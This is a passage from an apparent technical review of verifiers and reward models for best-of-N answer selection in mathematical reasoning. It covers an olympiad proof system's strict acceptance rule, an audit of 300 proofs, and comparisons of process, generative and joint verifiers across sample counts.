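4. Otherwise, the system picks up to 16 of the highest-ranked proofs, has the three versions revise them using the verifiers' criticisms, and returns to step 2. It stops after eight rounds.

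If the search accepts proofs from more than one version, the system uses a separate panel of 48 verdicts to choose between them. If the search accepts none, the system submits the highest-ranked proof.

### Why accepting a wrong proof costs more

When acceptance ends the search, a system that accepts a wrong proof stops before it can write a better one. If it rejects a correct proof, that proof keeps its high average score, will probably be chosen for revision, and can still be the final submission if nothing else passes.

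On Problem 6 at the olympiad, the search was still running at the time limit, so apparently no proof had passed all 16 checks. The system submitted its highest-ranked proof, which earned one point out of seven. Moshkov and colleagues let the search continue, and four hours later it found a new solution that independent mathematicians unofficially graded at four points. A looser rule might have accepted the first proof and ended the search.

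Rejecting a proof does little harm only if the proof stays in the pool. In a separate experiment, Moshkov and colleagues tried to save computation by giving each first-round proof three verdicts instead of up to 64 and sending only the top 32 on for revision. For problems that the standard system had solved in later rounds, they traced each accepted proof back to the first-round attempt it was developed from. The three-verdict filter had discarded that attempt in 44% of cases. Human experts graded the accepted proofs in 14 of those cases and found 13 fully correct. The 14th was for a problem whose statement lacked necessary assumptions.

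### An audit of 300 proofs

Moshkov and colleagues tested the acceptance rule on 300 proofs from a run on 30 practice problems, including all 25 proofs the system had accepted and 275 it had not. A jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 scored each proof from 0 to 7, and only a 7 counted as correct. The percentages imply 123 correct proofs and 177 wrong ones. The last column is the precision these rates would give if 10% of proofs were correct.

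| Verifiers | Verdicts required | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | Precision at 10% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% | 21% |
| RL | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% | 24% |
| SFT | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% | 43% |
| Public release and SFT | 16 of 16 | 3.4% | 75.6% | 44% |
| RL and SFT (used at the olympiad) | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% | 65% |
| All three | 24 of 24 | 1.1% | 82.9% | 63% |
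| RL and SFT | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% | 21% |
| RL and SFT | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% | 23% |

Allowing two dissenting verdicts out of 16 raised the number of wrong proofs accepted about 15-fold, from 2 to about 30, but only about doubled the number of correct ones, from 23 to about 50. By the reasoning behind Proposition 2, the looser rule therefore has a much lower precision ceiling. It accepted 17% of wrong proofs, and although the 95% interval is wide (6.5% to 27.9%), it doesn't overlap the stricter rule's interval (0% to 2.7%).

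These rates are useful for comparing rules but don't apply to everything the system writes. The audit deliberately included many high-scoring proofs, which are the hardest to judge. It also included every proof that passed the strict rule but only a sample of the others, so a looser rule would accept more proofs, both right and wrong, from the full pool than it did in the audit.

The SFT version alone accepted eight of the 177 wrong proofs. Adding eight verdicts from the RL version eliminated six of them, but adding eight from the public release eliminated only two. If the verifiers made their mistakes independently, the SFT and RL versions would both accept about one wrong proof, and they both accepted two. The SFT version and the public release would both accept two or three, but they both accepted six. The RL version was valuable as a second verifier because its mistakes rarely coincided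 with the SFT version's. The public release contributed little even as a third verifier, removing only two proofs, both correct.

No rule in the audit could have caught the last two errors, because all three versions gave both proofs eight perfect verdicts. The jury gave one proof 6 points because of a minor formal slip. It gave the other 0 because the proof relied on an invalid symmetry argument and a counterexample disproves its answer.

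The true share of wrong proofs accepted could be higher than 1.1%, because the jury also consists of language models and may miss some of the same errors as the verifiers. At the olympiad, both the system's own verifiers and the jury estimated a total of about 32 points, two more than the official graders awarded. The difference came entirely from Problems 3 and 6, where both overscored proofs that officially earned one point each. Human grading of the 23 accepted proofs that the jury scored as correct could show whether the jury made similar mistakes on them.

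## Verifiers whose accuracy kept rising with more samples

With some verifiers, accuracy was still rising at the largest N tested. But most of these experiments stopped at 128 samples or fewer, and Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy peak at about 400. A curve that is still rising at N = 64 could therefore peak at a larger N.

### OpenAI's second verifier

OpenAI ran the widest of these searches two years after its first verifier. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a process reward model and an outcome reward model, and used each to choose among up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. With the most solutions per problem, they solved 78% of the problems using the process model and about 72% using the outcome model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports this as an 8% relative gain from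 process labels.

According to OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, the process model was more accurate than the outcome model at every N, and its lead grew as N increased. Unless the outcome model was losing accuracy, the growing lead means the process model was still improving. The search used more than four times as many samples as the 2021 verifier had at its peak, so it covers the range where that verifier declined. With 500 problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points, so a one-point fall at large N would be hard to detect.

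Almost everything about the verifier had changed since 2021.

| | 2021 verifier | 2023 process reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | GSM8K | MATH |
| Starting model | GPT-3, 6 billion parameters | GPT-4 |
| Labels | One per solution, from the final answer | One per step, from people |
| Labelled solutions | About 750,000 | About 75,000 |
| Choice of solutions to label | Random | Mostly wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly |

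The 2023 labels form PRM800K, a public set of 800,000 step labels on solutions to 12,000 problems. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) describes how the team collected them. Random solutions supplied about 5% of the data. For the rest, the team repeated a loop:

1. Generate several solutions to each problem.
2. Rank them with the current process reward model.
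3. Show people the wrong solutions that the model found most convincing.

This loop finds the errors that matter most to a wide search. In the three-bin example, only 0.2% of samples are wrong answers in the top bin. A set of 100 random samples has about an 18% chance of containing one, whereas the highest-scored wrong answer among 1,000 samples has about an 86% chance of being one. Training the verifier on labels for those answers could lower their scores before a user's search finds them.

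The two large reward models were also trained on different solutions, so their 6-point difference can't be attributed to step labels alone. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller comparison in which the training solutions were identical and only the labels differed. They used the large process model to label each step for one set and each whole solution for another, and they checked final answers to make a third. They then trained reward models on each set and measured best-of-500 accuracy.

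Step labels gave the highest accuracy at every amount of training data. Whole-solution labels from the large process model came second and final-answer labels last. The main weakness of final-answer labels is that they count lucky answers as correct, and Lightman and colleagues warn that MATH probably exaggerates this problem. They consider the process model's whole-solution labels the fairer comparison because those labels represent subjects where lucky answers are rarer.

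This is good evidence that step labels improve selection in a wide search, but it covers only one value of N. A verifier that peaks at 100 samples and then declines could still beat another verifier at 500. OpenAI also said it was unknown how broadly the results would generalise beyond mathematics.

### Verifiers that write out their reasoning

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained language models to answer "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. One version answers immediately, while the other, GenRM-CoT, first writes a check of the solution. For GenRM-CoT, the system averages the scores from 32 separately written checks.

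In one example, Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to three streaming services at $10 each, with 20% off two of them. He saves $34. One solution charged him for only one of the two discounted services and got $42. An ordinary reward model, which outputs a score without any reasoning, gave this solution 0.999, while GenRM-CoT gave it 0.0015. In best-of-N, the ordinary model would probably submit the wrong solution, since hardly any correct solution could score higher.

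Zhang and colleagues gave every verifier the same solutions to choose from. For the MATH test, they trained the verifiers only on the much easier problems in GSM8K.

| Task | Size of GenRM-CoT | Largest N | Accuracy, single solution | Accuracy, largest N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words and joining their last letters | 2 billion parameters | 32 | 5.0% | 45.3% |
| GSM8K | 9 billion | 16 | 73.0% | 93.4% |
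| MATH-500 | 9 billion | 32 | 28.0% | 44.6% |

On the word tasks, GenRM-CoT came close to the accuracy of a perfect verifier. On MATH-500, it needed about 5 solutions to match the ordinary reward model's accuracy with 32. That comparison leaves out the work of verification. Checking 5 solutions 32 times each requires writing 160 checks, while the ordinary model only reads 32 solutions.

None of these curves reaches the sample counts at which Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy decline. On GSM8K, the dataset the two studies share, Zhang and colleagues stopped at 16 samples. Their range overlaps with the one in which Frick and colleagues' reward models lost accuracy, within 32 samples, but those losses were on programming tasks. Heimdall, which also reasons before its verdict, extends the range to 256 solutions, though it groups solutions by their answers instead of submitting the highest-scored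 one.

The GSM8K accuracy of V-STaR, the DPO-trained verifier of Hosseini and colleagues, levelled off at about 16 samples instead of continuing to rise. In transfer tests at N = 64, V-STaR still beat the earlier methods on 150 of the easiest MATH problems after training on GSM8K, and on HumanEval after training on MBPP.

### Scoring all the candidates together

The verifiers described so far give a candidate the same score whatever the other candidates are. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, built one that scores each candidate in the context of the rest:

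1. The generator writes N solutions, and the system saves the generator's internal representation of each final answer.
2. A single transformer layer, the basic unit of a language model, combines these representations. It can draw on all the candidates, on those with matching answers, or on one candidate alone.
3. The system adds in the share of candidates that gave the same answer.
4. It averages the raw scores of candidates with matching answers and converts the result into a probability that the answer is correct.
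5. It submits the answer with the highest probability.

The generator was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. Kim and colleagues trained separate verifiers for groups of 1, 4, 16 and 64 candidates, using 64 solutions to each of 224 problems. The verifier for groups of one is the control because it has the same structure but processes one candidate at a time. They tested the verifiers on 134 problems from AMC12, an American school competition, and 448 from each of four other sets. The table gives accuracy in percent.

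| Problems | Single sample | Control, N = 16 | Control, N = 64 | Control with weighted vote, N = 64 | Joint, N = 4 | Joint, N = 16 | Joint, N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 67.6 | 72.4 | 72.5 | 74.4 | 72.2 | 74.7 | 76.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 41.1 | 49.0 | 46.3 | 52.1 | 47.5 | 51.5 | 53.7 |
| AMC12 | 39.7 | 52.3 | 51.6 | 53.1 | 48.4 | 54.0 | 58.7 |
| AIME, 1983–2024 | 27.5 | 43.3 | 46.2 | 47.1 | 38.1 | 46.2 | 51.0 |
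| Omni-MATH | 24.3 | 31.0 | 31.8 | 31.8 | 28.9 | 32.0 | 35.4 |

With joint scoring, accuracy rose at every step on all five sets. Between 16 and 64 samples, the control lost 2.7 points on OlympiadBench, or about 12 problems, and 0.7 points on AMC12, which is only one problem. Kim and colleagues averaged over five training runs, whose results on OlympiadBench at N = 64 varied by about one point, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain the larger loss. But the pool held exactly 64 solutions per problem, so every figure at N = 64 comes from a single draw of candidates.

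Although the range is short, this is the most useful comparison among the rising curves because a closely matched verifier lost accuracy within it. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model that reads one solution at a time, avoided that decline without joint scoring. It gained accuracy from 16 to 64 samples on all five sets, though only 0.1 points on MATH.

A different verifier produced each of the joint figures, so they don't form a best-of-N curve in the usual sense. The proof that accuracy cannot fall if local precision never falls doesn't apply to them either, because it assumes that a new candidate leaves the other scores unchanged. Here, each new candidate can change all of them. For larger searches, Kim and colleagues split 128 or 256 candidates into groups of 64 and scored each group separately. They then compared the groups by their highest scores, much as best-of-N compares single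 candidates. The joint verifier beat the baselines on AIME in those tests, but the results show accuracy against running time rather than N.

On some benchmarks, much of the joint verifier's benefit comes from agreement between answers, which weighted voting also uses. On OlympiadBench, weighted voting with the control's scores recovered 5.8 points of the 7.4-point gap between the control and the joint verifier at N = 64. It recovered only 0.9 of 4.8 points on AIME and none of the gap on Omni-MATH.

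Kim and colleagues also trained the joint verifier with a faulty program for matching answers. When the matches were random, its accuracy on Omni-MATH fell from 34.8% to 33.6%. They call this robust, and weighted voting lost much more, falling to about the level of a single sample. But a simple baseline that scored each answer alone reached 33.4%, so reading the candidates together gained little on that set without usable matches. The advantage might therefore be small for proofs and long programs, which rarely match one another.

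### Averages that hide the shape

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, built a process reward model that allows for a solution recovering from a mistake. After each step, the model estimates two probabilities. The break probability is the chance that the step spoils reasoning that was valid so far, and the repair probability is the chance that it fixes reasoning that had gone wrong. The score after a step is

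score = previous score × (1 − break) + (1 − previous score) × repair

In one of the paper's examples, a solution simplifying 7/√75 had a score of 0.987 before a step proposed cancelling a common factor that didn't exist. The model gave that step a break probability of 0.600 and a repair probability of 0.358, so the score fell to 0.987 × 0.400 + 0.013 × 0.358 = 0.399. The next step did not use the false suggestion and correctly rewrote √75 as 5√3. Its break probability was 0.018 and its repair probability was 0.682, so the score rose to 0.802. Best-of-N chooses among solutions by their scores after the last step.

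The team trained this verifier on a fifth of PRM800K and a set of solutions labelled only by their outcomes. They then ran best-of-N on MATH-500 with six generators at N = 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. Averaged over the generators and the five values of N, accuracy was 74.4% with the new verifier, 74.1% with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 64.4% for single samples.

Accuracy averaged over N does not show whether accuracy rises or falls as N grows. Accuracies of 72, 74, 75, 75.5 and 75.5% average 74.4%, and so do 73, 75.5, 76, 75 and 72.5%, but the first series levels off while the second falls 3.5 points from its peak. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the new verifier avoids a decline, even within 128 samples.

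Gan and colleagues give separate figures for beam search, which kept four partial solutions and sampled 4, 8 or 12 continuations of each. With the 4-billion-parameter version of their verifier, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 76.0% to 78.6% and then 79.8%. On questions from China's college entrance exam, it rose from 63.5% to 65.8% and then 67.9%. With a conventional process reward model of the same size, trained on the step labels alone, accuracy on MATH-500 went from 62.3% to 59.8% and then 61.4%. These searches ranked at most 48 candidates at a step. With the 1.7-billion-parameter version of the new verifier, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 70.5% to 70.0% at the widest setting, a difference of two or three problems.

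### Why some verifiers might hold up

Training on convincing errors has the clearest theoretical case, since accuracy falls only if highly scored answers are wrong too often. Lightman and colleagues report that choosing convincing wrong solutions to label made their process reward model significantly better. This supports the method but doesn't show that it removes or delays a decline in accuracy. Showing that would require comparing two verifiers that differ only in this training over a range of N.

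V-STaR offers a weaker test. Hosseini and colleagues collected 16 solutions per training problem in each of three rounds and improved the generator after every round, so later errors came from a stronger model. They report that this system made better use of extra samples than one trained on a single round of 48 solutions per problem. However, the two systems also had different generators at test time, so the verifier's training data may not explain the whole difference. V-STaR also did not select errors by the verifier's score.

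Lightman and colleagues tested step labels with the training solutions held fixed, and the labels helped at N = 500. A result from Gan and colleagues seems to contradict this. Their verifier's average best-of-N accuracy was 72.0% when trained on step labels alone and 74.2% when trained on outcome labels alone, almost the same as with both. But they used different solutions for the two kinds of label, and a ranking model had already removed many doubtful outcome labels, so the experiment compares two datasets more than two ways of labelling the same data.

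Step labels don't guarantee that accuracy rises with more samples. The conventional process reward model in that study averaged 46.0% on solutions by DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model that solves 51.6% of the problems with a single sample, so accuracy must have fallen below the single-sample level for at least one N between 8 and 128. One possible cause is that PRM800K's labels stop at the first error in a solution, so they contain few examples of a model noticing a mistake and correcting it, which reasoning models often do.

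Zhang and colleagues held the generator and its solutions fixed and varied whether the verifier reasoned before giving its verdict. The version that answered immediately did about as well as an ordinary reward model or slightly better, and the version that reasoned first did much better. The reasoning version also trained on written checks and averaged 32 scores, so some of its gain may come from repetition. Reasoning without suitable training was not enough. In the same experiments, a larger model that was only prompted to write 32 checks did worse than the trained verifiers. Kim and colleagues likewise asked their 1.5-billion-parameter generator to compare 16 solutions and pick the best. It was right on 45.5% of AMC12 problems, while their joint verifier was right on 54.0% and took a tiny fraction of the time.

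The best evidence on verifier size comes from Gao and colleagues, who found that among verifiers trained on the same data, the damage term in their formula shrank as the verifier grew, though they did not test right-or-wrong answers. Gan and colleagues also held the training data fixed and found that accuracy rose with verifier size between 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters, but only in averages over N. A large verifier isn't essential, at least in small searches. At N = 64, the single-layer joint verifier beat the 7-billion-parameter process reward model on all five of Kim and colleagues' problem sets, helped by its access to the generator's internal representations.

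Easier problems could also keep accuracy rising with more samples, because best-of-N levels off at a higher accuracy when the generator is right more often. A verifier can therefore look more reliable on an easy benchmark than on a hard one, even if it separates right answers from wrong ones equally well on both.

Kim and colleagues' control allows a rough check of whether difficulty decides the shape of the accuracy curve, because the generator and verifier stay the same across the five problem sets. Between 16 and 64 samples, the only sizeable loss was on OlympiadBench, which the generator solves 41% of the time, while accuracy rose on the harder AIME (27%) and Omni-MATH (24%). If difficulty decided the shape, accuracy should have fallen on the hardest sets first. The problem sets differ in more than difficulty, so this doesn't rule out an effect of difficulty. Difficulty is also a poor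 explanation for the contrast between OpenAI's two verifiers, since the one that held up to 1,860 samples was tested on the harder benchmark.
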